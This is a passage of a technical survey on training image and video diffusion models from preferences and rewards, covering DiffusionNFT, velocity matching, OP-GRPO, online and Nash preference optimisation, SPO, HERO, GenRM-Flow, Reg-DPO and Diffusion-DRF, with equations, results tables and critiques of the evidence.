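HPSv2 and PickScore learned from human comparisons, so Diffusion-DRO and RealAlign use paired labels indirectly. Any preference training of Qwen-Image or Gemini also affects the images that Adv-GRPO and FAIL learn from.

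Chen and colleagues also tested RealAlign without its selection steps: the colour filter, the check for visible damage and the PickScore ranking. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its PickScore fell from 21.04 to 20.88 and its ImageReward from 0.38 to 0.22. The original model scored 20.65 and 0.16, so selection accounted for about 40% of the gain on PickScore and over 70% of the gain on ImageReward. The photographs still improved both scores without these steps, but photography sites had already chosen them for their appearance.

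Using a reward model to choose demonstrations is still safer in one respect than training against it. The reward model scores a fixed collection once, so the generator can't search for new images that it overrates. But keeping only 500 images out of a million can select for the reward model's errors. If one image in 2,000 had a fault that made HPSv2 strongly overrate it, such images could fill the entire set. A person could look through 500 images and remove the faulty ones, which would be impractical with the hundreds of thousands that a reinforcement learning run may generate.

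Another problem with photographs is that many prompts ask for fantasy art or cartoons, and a photograph contains no direct information about what makes a good cartoon. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the photographs with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a website where users share and react to such images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore rose from 21.04 to 21.57 and ImageReward from 0.38 to 0.74. Scores on the other four measures, including DeQA, also improved.

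Those scores may favour the look of generated images, since most of the reward models learned mainly from them. A human study of RealAlign with 18 participants gives some support to training on photographs. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on photographs beat the original model on 11 of 15 anime prompts and 11 of 15 concept-art prompts. Against Diffusion-DPO it won 9 and 10 of 15, margins too small to show which is better. The model apparently learned something from photographs that helps with drawings, perhaps about composition. But no one asked people to compare the photograph-trained model with the Civitai-trained one. The popularity of the Civitai images is also itself a record of what people like, much like the single-image labels that Diffusion-KTO was designed to use.

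## Can a model learn from its own fresh samples without policy gradients?

Adv-GRPO and FAIL-PG learn from the generator's new images through a policy gradient, which needs a random sampler and a record of every denoising step. Ordinary denoising training needs only a finished image. But it can only make that image more likely, and many of a generator's own images are poor. Reward-weighted regression gives poor images little weight, so it learns almost nothing from them.

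### Training on good and bad images with one network

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, extended the denoising loss so that it also learns from bad images. In each round, the generator makes 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The program converts an image's raw reward R into a number between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ · clip( (R − mean(R)) / Z, −1, 1 )

The mean covers the images for the same prompt, and Z sets the scale. Zheng and colleagues interpret r as the probability that the image is good, so an average image gets 0.5.

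Suppose we sort the generator's images into a good pile and a bad pile, and each image has probability r of landing in the good one. If four equally likely images have r = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, they make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the good pile, and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the bad pile. The average r is 0.6 in the good pile, 0.5 in the original output and 0.4 in the bad pile, so a generator that reproduced the good pile would improve on the original.

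Each pile has its own ideal velocity at any noisy image. A velocity prediction is an average over all the clean images that could lie under the noise, so the velocity of the generator that made the images is a weighted average of the other two:

v_old = α·v⁺ + (1 − α)·v⁻

Here v⁺ is the velocity for the good pile, v⁻ is the velocity for the bad pile, and α is the average r of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. The three velocities lie on one line, and the direction of improvement is from v⁻ towards v⁺.

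Training a separate network on each pile would reveal this direction, but DiffusionNFT needs to train only one. It builds two "implicit" velocities from the network's prediction v_θ and a frozen v_old:

v⁺_θ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ

v⁻_θ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ

L(θ) = E[ r·‖v⁺_θ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻_θ − v‖² ]

The target v is the usual flow-matching target, the noise minus the image. In this method β controls the size of the change, not the strength of a KL penalty.

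With β = 1, v⁺_θ is v_θ, and v⁻_θ is 2v_old − v_θ, the new prediction reflected through the old one. Training on a good image is then ordinary denoising training. For a bad image, training fits the reflected prediction to the image, which moves v_θ in the opposite direction.

Suppose that a velocity is a single number, v_old is 1.0, and the target for some image is 1.4. If r = 1, the best prediction is 1.4. If r = 0, the reflection should be 1.4, so the best prediction is 0.6. An average image, with r = 0.5, leaves the prediction at 1.0. In general, the loss for one image is lowest at

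v_θ = v_old + (2r − 1)·(v − v_old)/β

Even the worst image therefore has a definite target, whereas the loss in Diffusion-DPO can keep falling as the policy gets worse at denoising the losing image.

Averaged over all images, the ideal prediction moves 2α/β of the way from v_old to v⁺. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *MeanFlowNFT* that it equals v⁺ when β = 2α. But α varies between noisy images, while Zheng and colleagues fix β at 1 or 0.1. With β = 0.1, the ideal prediction can overshoot v⁺ about tenfold. The proof that the new policy is better therefore covers an idealised version of the method.

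When Zheng and colleagues removed the loss term for bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately. They contrast this with language models, where training only on good samples works fairly well.

### Comparing DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO

DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The two runs started from different scores because Flow-GRPO used classifier-free guidance and DiffusionNFT did not. The original model scores 0.63 with guidance and 0.24 without it, so guidance alone would have supplied a little over half of DiffusionNFT's gain.

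It still finished higher, and the trained model no longer needs the second prediction that guidance requires at every step. Measured in hours instead of steps, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO across four tasks. Part of the saving comes from the sampler. Because the loss needs no step probabilities, DiffusionNFT can use the deterministic samplers designed for flow models, which also produced better training images than random samplers in the team's tests.

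Zheng and colleagues then trained one model on five rewards. It scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text accuracy and 23.80 on PickScore, compared with 0.95, 0.92 and 23.50 for three separate Flow-GRPO models. ImageReward was not one of the five rewards, so it is a partly independent check. The model's ImageReward score rose to 1.49, compared with 1.29 for the Flow-GRPO model trained on PickScore.

Zheng and colleagues call their method off-policy because the training images come from a slowly updated copy of the policy. After each round, the program updates the copy's weights:

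θ_old ← η·θ_old + (1 − η)·θ

With η = 0, the copy that generates the images is always identical to the policy, and training started fast but became unstable and could collapse. With η = 0.9, training was stable but slow, so DiffusionNFT starts with a small η and raises it. A policy gradient would have to use the ratio ρₜ to correct for the difference between the copy and the policy. DiffusionNFT needs no such correction, because its loss already measures change relative to the copy.

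The method is only loosely off-policy, though, because the copy that generates the images is recent and the program deletes its images after every round. The derivation also requires v_old to be the velocity of the model that made the images, so it does not carry over directly to a public dataset from other generators.

### Velocity matching

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, showed that DiffusionNFT is a special case of a simpler loss:

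L(θ) = ½ · E[ w·‖v_θ − v‖² + b(w)·‖v_θ − v_anchor‖² ]

The loss pulls the prediction towards good images, which have a positive weight w, and pushes it away from bad ones, which have a negative w. The anchor is another model's velocity, and b(w) sets how strongly the loss holds the prediction near it. DiffusionNFT is the case where w = 2r − 1, b = β − w and the anchor is the slowly updated copy. RAM, a method from control theory, gives the same updates as this loss when the anchor is the frozen reference model and b = 1.

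Without an anchor, the loss for a bad image keeps falling as the prediction moves away from that image, much as in Diffusion-DPO. DiffusionNFT avoids this because w and b always add up to a positive number, β. Yet Choi and colleagues used no anchor in their main video experiments, and training for 90 rounds still improved the model. In a separate test, anchoring to the original model with guidance raised the VBench score for matching the prompt from 76.3 to 78.9, while the overall score fell from 84.4 to 84.2.

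The table shows their results for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the video model Wan2.1. They sampled the trained models without guidance. "Motion" is VBench's measure of how much movement the videos contain.

| Training | VBench overall | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| None, without guidance | 76.0 | 54.2 |
| None, with guidance | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| RAM | 82.0 | 61.1 |
| DiffusionNFT | 83.0 | 63.9 |
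| Velocity matching, VideoAlign reward only | 71.0 | 2.8 |
| Velocity matching, VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 80.4 | 5.6 |
| Velocity matching, with an added motion reward | 84.1 | 75.0 |

The original model with guidance did slightly better than DiffusionNFT, so on this benchmark most of what these methods achieved was to make guidance unnecessary. Velocity matching takes an estimated 5.8 GPU-hours for a round of 256 videos, compared with 13.5 for Flow-GRPO.

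The last three rows use the same algorithm and differ only in the reward. VideoAlign is a reward model that scores a video's visual quality, its motion and how well it matches its prompt. Training on it alone produced almost motionless videos, even though motion quality was part of the reward. Replacing its visual-quality score with HPSv3 raised the overall score by more than nine points but barely restored movement. Only a reward that measured movement directly, by tracking how pixels shift between frames, restored it fully. All of these runs used fresh samples, which kept the training data up to date but did not correct flaws in the reward.

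Huang and colleagues adapted DiffusionNFT to generators that need only a few steps. These generators predict the average velocity u over an interval from time t to an earlier time s, whereas DiffusionNFT's loss needs the velocity at a single moment. The two are related by

v = u + (t − s)·du/dt

The program uses this formula to calculate v, then applies DiffusionNFT's loss to it, leaving the fast sampler unchanged. The resulting version of Wan2.1 scored 84.33 on VBench with four steps. LongCat-Video, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 82.57 with 50 steps.

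### Replaying old samples

Policy gradients can also use older samples, provided the program corrects for how the model has changed since it generated them. Flow-GRPO discards all its images after each round, whereas *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the best ones for reuse. It stores the highest-scoring image from a group, along with its denoising path and the probability of each step. It keeps at most one image per prompt and gradually lowers the stored rewards, so that newer images replace older ones. For a minority of the prompts in each batch, it generates one fewer image and uses a stored one instead.

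A stored path came from an older policy, p_off, and not from p_old, the policy at the start of the current round. The obvious correction is to replace p_old with p_off in the ratio ρₜ. But clipping is meant to limit how far the policy moves within one round, and the distance from a much older policy may already exceed that limit. In practice, this correction caused the program to clip more than 40% of the replayed samples. Zhang and colleagues instead leave ρₜ alone and multiply the contribution of the whole path by

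W = Πₜ p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_off(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

If each of ten steps is 10% less likely under p_old than under p_off, W is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the path counts about a third as much as a new one. This weighting reduced the clipped share to 11.8%.

In the last denoising steps, the sampler adds so little noise that a tiny change in the network makes a stored step look almost impossible, and W becomes unreliable. The program therefore follows the stored path only up to a late step, then uses the current policy to finish the image. Training became unstable when either this change or W was removed.

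On average across three image tasks, OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2% of the steps. After 1,020 steps, OP-GRPO scored 0.88 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68, although their best scores were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.95. These step counts are not comparable with those in the DiffusionNFT paper, because Zhang and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO for only 1,600 steps. Replaying more old samples sped up learning further but made training less stable and sometimes caused it to diverge.

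The weight W corrects for a path's age, but not for the fact that the program keeps only the best path in each group. If the reward model badly overrates an image, the program is likely to keep that image in the buffer and train on it again.

### Ranking fresh samples

The preference loss from Diffusion-DPO also works with fresh images. Online DPO generates several images for a prompt, has a judge rank them, and trains on the best and worst as winner and loser. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, tested a version that generates eight images and scores them with five models: PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. The method ranks the images on each score and averages the ranks.

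Choosing the extremes helps because images from one generator tend to be close in quality. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of eight are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random images. But the judge's largest errors are also likely to be at the extremes.

Averaged over the five scores, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with online DPO beat the original model's 75% of the time on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. Ordinary training on the fresh winners alone gave a win rate of 51%. On SDXL it made the model worse, with a win rate of 43%, compared with 74% for online DPO. Hu and colleagues blame the quality of the training images, which the generator made in only ten steps. A model that imitates mediocre winners learns to make mediocre images, but it can still improve by learning from the difference between winners and losers. DiffusionNFT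 similarly collapsed when it trained only on good images.

The same five models judged the training images and the final results, so these win rates mainly show that the method is good at raising those models' scores.

### Dropping the single score

Online DPO still assumes that each image has one hidden score. Suppose instead that people prefer image A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. A generator that always makes A would lose to one that always makes C. A generator that makes each image a third of the time would win half its comparisons against any opponent. A policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time is called a Nash equilibrium.

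Hu and colleagues use this as the goal of their own method, Diff.-NPO (diffusion Nash preference optimisation). They describe training as a game between two policies:

J(p₁, p₂) = E[ P(x₁ over x₂) ] − τ·KL(p₁ ‖ p_ref) + τ·KL(p₂ ‖ p_ref)

P(x₁ over x₂) is the probability that people prefer image x₁ from p₁ to image x₂ from p₂. The policy p₁ is optimised to raise J and p₂ to lower it, and each is penalised for moving away from the reference model. At the equilibrium, the two policies are the same.

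To approach it, each new policy tries to raise its win rate against the previous one while staying close to both the previous policy and the reference model. Calculating that win rate exactly would take too many comparisons, so the practical method trains on ranked pairs with a logistic loss:

L = −E[ log σ( βT·ωₜ · ( M_θ − γ·M_ref − (1 − γ)·M_prev ) ) ]

M is the denoising error on the loser minus the error on the winner, calculated for the current policy, the reference model and the previous policy. With γ = 1, the previous policy drops out and the method becomes online DPO. With γ = 0, the fixed reference drops out, so nothing keeps the policy close to the original model.

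A value of ½ worked best on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average ImageReward score was 0.89, compared with 0.69 for online DPO and 0.05 for the original model. The average win rate over the original was 78% on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, three or four points above online DPO.

However, the experiment doesn't test the argument about cycles. Averaging the ranks puts each group of eight images in a single order, so preferences within a group can never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The gain more likely comes from measuring progress partly against a recent policy. Kang and colleagues had found a similar benefit from updating the reference model when training on fixed pairs.

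### Comparing images step by step

DiffusionNFT and online DPO both apply one judgement to a whole image, whereas step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) makes a comparison at each denoising step. Liang, Yuan and colleagues designed SPO to improve how images look, and describe it in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*.

The generator produces four candidates for the next step from one partly noisy image. A preference model picks the best and worst, and the program applies the DPO loss to the probabilities of those two steps. It then continues from a random candidate. The four candidates share a layout, so the comparison is mostly about detail. On SDXL, one step changed the image too little for a reliable comparison, so the program takes four steps before each comparison.

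Continuing from a randomly selected candidate raised PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the original model's 20.53 to 21.43, while always continuing from the best candidate lowered it to 17.87. Liang and colleagues think that a biased choice prevents the model from learning from a wide enough range of paths.

The judge has to assess images that still contain noise. Liang and colleagues therefore trained PickScore further on Pick-a-Pic pairs, adding the same noise to both images and giving the network the step number. When they used the ordinary PickScore model as the judge instead, the generator ended up worse than before training. But the new judge's training relies on the assumption that the preferred image remains preferable after both become noisy. So although SPO doesn't apply a verdict on the final image to every step of generation, its judge was trained by applying labels for finished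 images to noisy ones.

In a study with ten evaluators and 300 pairs of SDXL images, SPO beat Diffusion-DPO 58% to 23% on visual appeal, with the rest draws, and 34% to 24% on matching the prompt. SPO did less well on GenEval, where it raised SDXL's score from 53 to 55 while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 60. This is consistent with SPO's method, which compares details and leaves the layout mostly alone.

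Training SDXL with SPO took 234 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge, compared with 4,800 for Diffusion-DPO. Liang and colleagues say SPO can't be applied to flow-matching models because those models usually use deterministic samplers. The random sampler in Flow-GRPO may remove that obstacle.

### Who judges the fresh samples?

| Method | Type of update | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | Denoising loss | Rules and learned scores |
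| Velocity matching | Denoising loss | Learned scores, and a motion tracker for video |
| OP-GRPO | Policy gradient | Rules or PickScore |
| Online DPO, Diff.-NPO | Preference loss | Average rank from five scoring models |
| SPO | Preference loss | PickScore, retrained on noisy images |
| D3PO | Preference loss | People |
| HERO | Policy gradient | People, through a small network |

Only D3PO and HERO have people judge the new images during training. D3PO does this without a policy gradient, so it comes closest to combining fresh data, a sound judge and a simple loss, but it needs thousands of human judgements for each task.

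HERO needs fewer labels than D3PO. To correct deformed hands, Hiranaka and colleagues used 1,152 labels and raised the share of normal hands from 12% to 34%, while D3PO had reached 33% with about 5,000. For each of four other prompts, an evaluator labelled 64 images in each of eight rounds, or 512 images per prompt.

Much of the saving comes from turning simple labels into graded rewards. After each round, HERO trains a small network to place good images closer than bad ones to the image marked best, then rewards each image by its similarity to that image. On one prompt, this led to a success rate of 91%, compared with 78% when every good image earned 1 and every bad image 0. HERO then updates the generator with DDPO and starts most new images from noise close to the noise that produced good images before.

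Success rates rose from 35% to 81% for "photo of one blue rose in a vase", and from 42% to 75% for a black cat in a cardboard box. For mountains seen from a train window, HERO reached 99.5%, but rewriting the prompt with GPT-4 was enough to reach 94%. The final-round images used to measure success also started from the selected noise, so the results reflect a good choice of starting noise as well as changes to the generator.

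Training also needs fewer labels when what a model learns from one prompt improves its results on others. Training separately on each of the 58,960 prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2, at 512 labels per prompt, would take about 30 million labels. Hiranaka and colleagues found some transfer between related prompts. After they trained a model on a single prompt to avoid nudity, the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87%, again using the saved noise.

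## Why is the choice harder for video?

Labels that carry over from one prompt to another would be even more useful for video, because clips take longer to judge than images and much longer to generate. A clip can also fail in ways that no single frame shows. *Video Generation Models*, a survey of post-training by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), points out that small errors in individual frames build up over time. It adds that developers' goals can conflict, since making a video more stable can make it less expressive, and that reliable labels for movement are scarce and expensive.

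### What it costs to make and judge a clip

Most video generators compress a clip into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and denoise all of its frames together. The network compares every part of the latent with every other part. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *VIGOR* that the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parts, so a clip twice as long needs roughly four times as much. They say that large models and slow sampling have led most researchers to train video generators offline.

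Choi and colleagues estimate that a Flow-GRPO round of 256 videos takes 13.5 GPU-hours, or about three GPU-minutes per video including the update, for a model with only 1.3 billion parameters. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used 64 A100 GPUs to train the open model HunyuanVideo-1.5 and still generated only four clips per prompt. Training clips had 81 frames and 20 denoising steps, compared with 121 and 40 in testing. *Diffusion-APO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 64,000 GPU-hours for its full training process, or two weeks on 192 H200 GPUs. That is more than 13 times the 4,800 GPU-hours reported for Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, even though the H200 is a newer chip.

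Small groups also make GRPO's comparisons less reliable. With four samples, the standard error of the group's average score is half a standard deviation. With the 24 images per group that Flow-GRPO used, it is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Labelling is slow too. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators spent about 20 seconds on each 5-second clip and took around ten days to label 9,788 pairs. Only 10.9% of the pairs had a winner that was both good and clearly better than the loser. If one person labelled each clip once, that is about 109 hours for 1,067 such pairs, or about six minutes each.

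Fu, He and colleagues (2026) collected a larger dataset for *GenRM-Flow*. Ten generators, including Kling, Sora and Wan, made 48,757 videos for 7,170 prompts, and 40 trained annotators compared videos made from the same prompt. They judged movement, looking for deformed bodies, objects that passed through each other, and things that changed or vanished between frames. The team discarded ties and pairs with low agreement, then rebalanced the rest, leaving 84,597 pairs.

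Often neither clip is good. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows three clips from one prompt in which the limbs all move badly, so an annotator would struggle to choose a winner. People also find it hard to choose between clips from different versions of a model. Wang and his co-authors showed eight annotators pairs of clips, one from their trained model and one from the original, and asked which matched the prompt better. Half of the answers were ties.

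### Reward models that score movement

Researchers first applied image reward models to one frame at a time, which, as Du and colleagues note, ignores how the frames fit together. Later reward models score whole clips. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) introduced one of them, VideoAlign (also called VideoReward), a vision-language model trained on human preference pairs.

The same paper adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow-matching models as Flow-DPO, and found that the conversion makes the strength of the penalty vary with the timestep t. A flow model's estimate of the noise is xₜ + (1 − t)·v, so an error in the velocity v becomes a noise error (1 − t) times as large. The loss uses squared errors, so writing it in terms of velocity multiplies β by (1 − t)², which is 0.81 at t = 0.1 but only 0.01 at t = 0.9. The paper argues that this keeps the policy too close to the reference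 model at low noise (small t) and worsens results on some tasks.

*DanceGRPO* (2025) brought GRPO to video, covering both text-to-video generation and image-to-video generation, in which the model continues from a given picture. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists aesthetics, prompt match and motion among DanceGRPO's rewards. *DanceGRPO* reports gains of up to 181% over its baselines, on measures that include VideoAlign. Percentages are a poor way to express gains in a preference score, because adding a constant to every score changes the percentage without changing which videos win.

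Later comparisons are less favourable. Wang and his co-authors tested GRPO on HunyuanVideo-1.5 using VBench-2.0, a benchmark that covers creativity, common sense, control, human figures and physics. The original model scored 54.09. With the random sampler from SAGE-GRPO, a more recent variant, GRPO scored 54.18 when VideoAlign was the reward and 54.82 with the best of three other reward models. With DanceGRPO's sampler and a general vision-language model as the judge, it scored 50.84, below the original model.

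*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports similar results for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. The original model scored 52.99 on VBench-2.0, while the best checkpoints from Flow-GRPO and Flow-DPO scored 50.64 and 50.27. Training with VideoAlign's gradient raised the score to 53.55, but the score then fell with further training. The benchmark's diversity score fell from 58.6 to 52.4 with VideoAlign, and to 29.5 with PickScore, which was trained on still images.

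The two papers share several authors, and both propose alternatives to the methods that did badly, so those methods may not have been run with the best settings. But human voters in Ye and colleagues' study also preferred the original model to both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO.

### Using the generator as the judge

VideoAlign can only score decoded video, and a very noisy latent does not decode into anything recognisable, so it cannot score the early steps, when the layout and movement take shape. Fu and colleagues avoid decoding by turning a video generator into the reward model.

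They fine-tune a copy of Wan2.1 on 79,797 of their preference pairs using the DPO loss. They then freeze this copy and use its implicit reward as a score for other videos:

r(xₜ, c) = β · ( ‖v_ref(xₜ, t, c) − v‖² − ‖v_judge(xₜ, t, c) − v‖² )

Here v is the usual flow-matching target. A clip scores well if the fine-tuned copy predicts its velocity better than the original model does. Diffusion-DPO uses the same quantity in its loss, but here it guides the training of a separate policy on new samples.

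For each prompt, the policy generates G clips with a deterministic sampler. The program adds noise to the finished clips, scores them, and calculates

Aᵢ = G · exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) − 1

It then trains the policy's velocity towards v_old + Aᵢ·(v − v_old), where v_old is the prediction of the policy that made the clips and v is the clip's own velocity. If four clips have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.30, −0.30, −0.30 and 0.90. For the best clip, the target lies 90% of the way from the old prediction to the clip's velocity. For each of the others, it lies 30% of the distance between the old prediction and that clip's velocity, but in the opposite direction. Like DiffusionNFT, this update, called FlowAWR, learns from good and bad samples without a policy gradient. When the team used raw rewards instead of comparing them within the group, training collapsed within 250 steps.

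The table compares this judge with VideoAlign and with PAVRM, which trains a separate scoring network on a generator's internal features. The team trained all three judges on the same pairs. Accuracy is the share of 4,800 held-out pairs on which a judge chose the same winner as the annotators. "Movement" is the trained model's score on VBench's motion measure.

| Judge | Accuracy, 1.3B model | Movement, 1.3B model | Accuracy, 14B model | Movement, 14B model |
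|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.2 | – | 65.5 |
| VideoAlign | 78.3% | 67.5 | 78.3% | 70.4 |
| PAVRM | 76.1% | 67.8 | 82.6% | 71.8 |
| GenRM-Flow | 86.8% | 73.5 | 89.0% | 74.9 |

VideoAlign has the same accuracy in both columns because it contains no part of Wan. GenRM-Flow also remained accurate in the noisiest fifth of steps, with 81.0% for the smaller model and 84.6% for the larger.

The accuracy figures may be too optimistic. Fu and his co-authors held out pairs at random from about 12 per prompt, so almost every test pair shared its prompt, and probably some of its videos, with training pairs. A judge that has learned that clip A beats B and B beats C has an advantage when comparing A with C. The pairs also came from ten generators of very different quality, and they had removed the close cases. When the judge is used to train a video model, it has to compare clips from that one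 model, which differ much less.

The gains after training are on automatic measures, and more movement is not always better. VBench's scores for smoothness and human action also rose, so the extra motion is less likely to be just flicker. As in Diffusion-DPO, the noised clips are not states that the policy passed through, so the reward at a given step doesn't assess the action the policy took at that step.

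### Automatic pairs and mixed training

VideoDPO combines several measures of video quality into one score and uses it to make preference pairs automatically. This removes the labelling cost, but any error in the score carries over to the pairs. Du and colleagues say that such combined scores work mainly for short videos.

Yin and colleagues use a much narrower score, which measures whether a scene keeps the same three-dimensional shape as the camera moves. A vision network called VGGT estimates the camera's position and the depth of each point. They use these estimates to predict where a point in one frame should appear in another, then measure the distance to where a tracking program finds it. For each prompt, the clip with the smallest average distance is the winner and the one with the largest is the loser, which gave 25,600 pairs without any annotators. A motionless clip would do very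 well on this test, so they added a term to the training loss that penalises still videos.

Zhu and colleagues argue that video reward models are too immature to rely on, and that the lack of good open ones exposes training to the reward models' biases. They use preference pairs throughout, drawn from several sources.

Diffusion-APO changes which noise levels the DPO loss is applied to. Diffusion-DPO normally trains on random levels from the whole range, but a sampler uses only a few of them, so Diffusion-APO trains near those. It also adds up the gradients from five levels before each update, with four of the levels taken from the noisiest fifth of the range, because gradients from a single level were unstable.

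The first test used an image-to-video version of Wan2.1 and 19,000 human-labelled pairs, each with a clean winner and a distorted loser. Human evaluators found distortion in 21% of the original model's videos, 15% after training with Diffusion-DPO and 8% after training with Diffusion-APO, which used about as much computation.

They then trained Wan2.2 in stages:

| Stage | Source of pairs | Distorted videos afterwards |
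|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 14.0% |
| Online | Two fresh clips, ranked by a vision-language model | 7.5% |
| Half-online | One labelled clip and one fresh clip | 7.5% |
| Offline | 50,000 human-labelled pairs | 5.0% |
| Building guidance into the model to speed up sampling | – | 7.0% |
| Offline again | Pairs aimed at the new faults | 4.5% |

The half-online stage, meant to make the model follow instructions better, compares labelled clips with newly generated ones. A good labelled clip counts as the winner, and one that doesn't match its prompt counts as the loser. In a blind test, evaluators preferred the new version in 86 cases and the old one in 22, with 148 ties.

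The online stage still uses a learned judge, a vision-language model that the team trained on human preference pairs to pick the better of two clips. This stage produced the largest fall in distortion, so the results give little reason to reject learned judges. The later fall from 7.5% to 5.0% suggests that human labels exposed faults that the judge had not detected. But the team did not test whether running the online stage for longer would have had the same effect, and on a test set of 400 videos the fall would be from 30 distorted clips to 20.

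### Real clips as winners

As with photographs, a developer can use filmed video as the winner and the model's own clip as the loser, which avoids the need for a reward model or paired human labels.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to CogVideoX-5B, an image-to-video model. Their dataset, RealAction-5K, contains clips of everyday human activities from the stock-footage site Pexels. A vision-language model filtered out poor clips, and people checked the rest for correct actions. For each real clip, the generator made three losing clips from the same caption. Training used a DPO loss on the predicted clean video, with a reference model that slowly followed the policy.

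Ten people rated results from 18 test cases. For overall quality, the model trained with RealDPO scored 73, compared with 66 for the original model and 61 for DPO on generated pairs chosen by VideoAlign. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same real clips scored 58, below the original. The order is encouraging for learning from the model's own mistakes, but with so few cases it could easily change. On the same test cases, Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, gave much closer scores for movement, with 90.2% for the original and 91.7% for RealDPO.

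Du and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale with the 14-billion-parameter image-to-video version of Wan2.1. They removed static and heavily edited footage, and gave all clips the same resolution, frame rate and length so that the model couldn't use format to distinguish winners from losers. Each generated clip started from a frame of the real one, so the two were closely matched. They compared 4,932 of these pairs with the same number of human-labelled pairs of generated clips.

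They also changed the loss, because under plain DPO the errors on winners and losers again rose together, and the videos developed a grid-like blur. Reg-DPO adds ordinary training on the winner:

L = L_DPO + r · ‖v − v_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where the second term is calculated on the winning clip. In the earlier worked example, a policy with errors of 0.098 on the winner and 0.103 on the loser had a DPO loss of 0.313, and so did a policy with errors of 0.103 and 0.108. With r = 50, the totals become 5.21 and 5.46, so the loss now favours the policy that is better at denoising the winner. By default, r equals the current strength of the DPO gradient, which makes the pull towards the winner twice as strong as the push away from the loser.

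Evaluators compared about 495 pairs of test videos for visual quality:

| Comparison | First preferred | Same | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on real winners vs original model | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| DPO on real winners vs DPO on labelled pairs | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| DPO on real winners vs DPO on both sets | 49% | 22% | 29% |
| Reg-DPO vs original model | 62% | 15% | 22% |
| Reg-DPO vs ordinary fine-tuning on the real clips | 52% | 19% | 29% |
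| Reg-DPO vs DPO on real winners | 53% | 21% | 26% |

This is much stronger evidence than RealDPO's user study. Adding the labelled pairs to the real ones made the results worse, even though it doubled the data. Ordinary fine-tuning made the videos more static, lowering VBench's movement score from 52.1 to 46.9, whereas Reg-DPO raised it to 54.3. The model therefore learned something from the losing clips that it did not learn from the real clips alone.

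Real footage has the same drawbacks as other demonstrations. It contains no dragons or cartoons, and training always treats it as the preferred clip, even when the generated clip follows the caption better.

### Asking a general vision-language model

*Diffusion-DRF* keeps a learned judge but does not train it on preferences. The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model with frozen weights. For each real clip, a language model turns the caption into yes/no questions about content, physical plausibility and visual quality. The reference answer to every question is "yes" followed by a short explanation. The training set contains 5,077 captioned clips and 24,252 questions.

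During training, Wan2.1 generates a new clip from the caption, and the program measures how likely the judge would be to give the reference answer after seeing it:

L = −average of log p( next word | generated clip, question, earlier words of the reference answer )

If the clip shows the brown dog that the caption describes, the judge might give "yes" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If the dog is missing, the probability might be 0.2 and the loss 1.61. The program backpropagates this loss through the judge and the last few denoising steps to the generator's weights. For physics and visual quality, the judge also receives the real clip for comparison.

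The VBench-2.0 score rose from 52.99 to 55.38. Sixteen annotators compared the trained and original models on 200 prompts, with three clips per prompt from each. They judged the trained model's clips a better match in 29% of cases and the original's in 17%, with 54% ties.

Much of Diffusion-DRF's benefit depended on combining three types of question. Training on only one type gave a score below the original model's, which suggests that the generator exploited each type when it was used alone. Without real clips, or with clips from other prompts, the gain was within the normal variation between runs. Diffusion-DRF therefore needs a matching real clip for every training prompt, as RealDPO and Reg-DPO do, although it never trains the generator to reproduce real footage. Training also collapsed after about 3,000 steps and used 3.2 times as many GPU-hours as training on VideoAlign.

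Wang and colleagues score each clip by the judge's answers to similar questions and train with GRPO. Their method calculates which parts of the clip most affect each answer and concentrates the update on those parts. If the prompt asks for a grand piano and the clip shows a keyboard, most of the correction goes to the region showing the keyboard.

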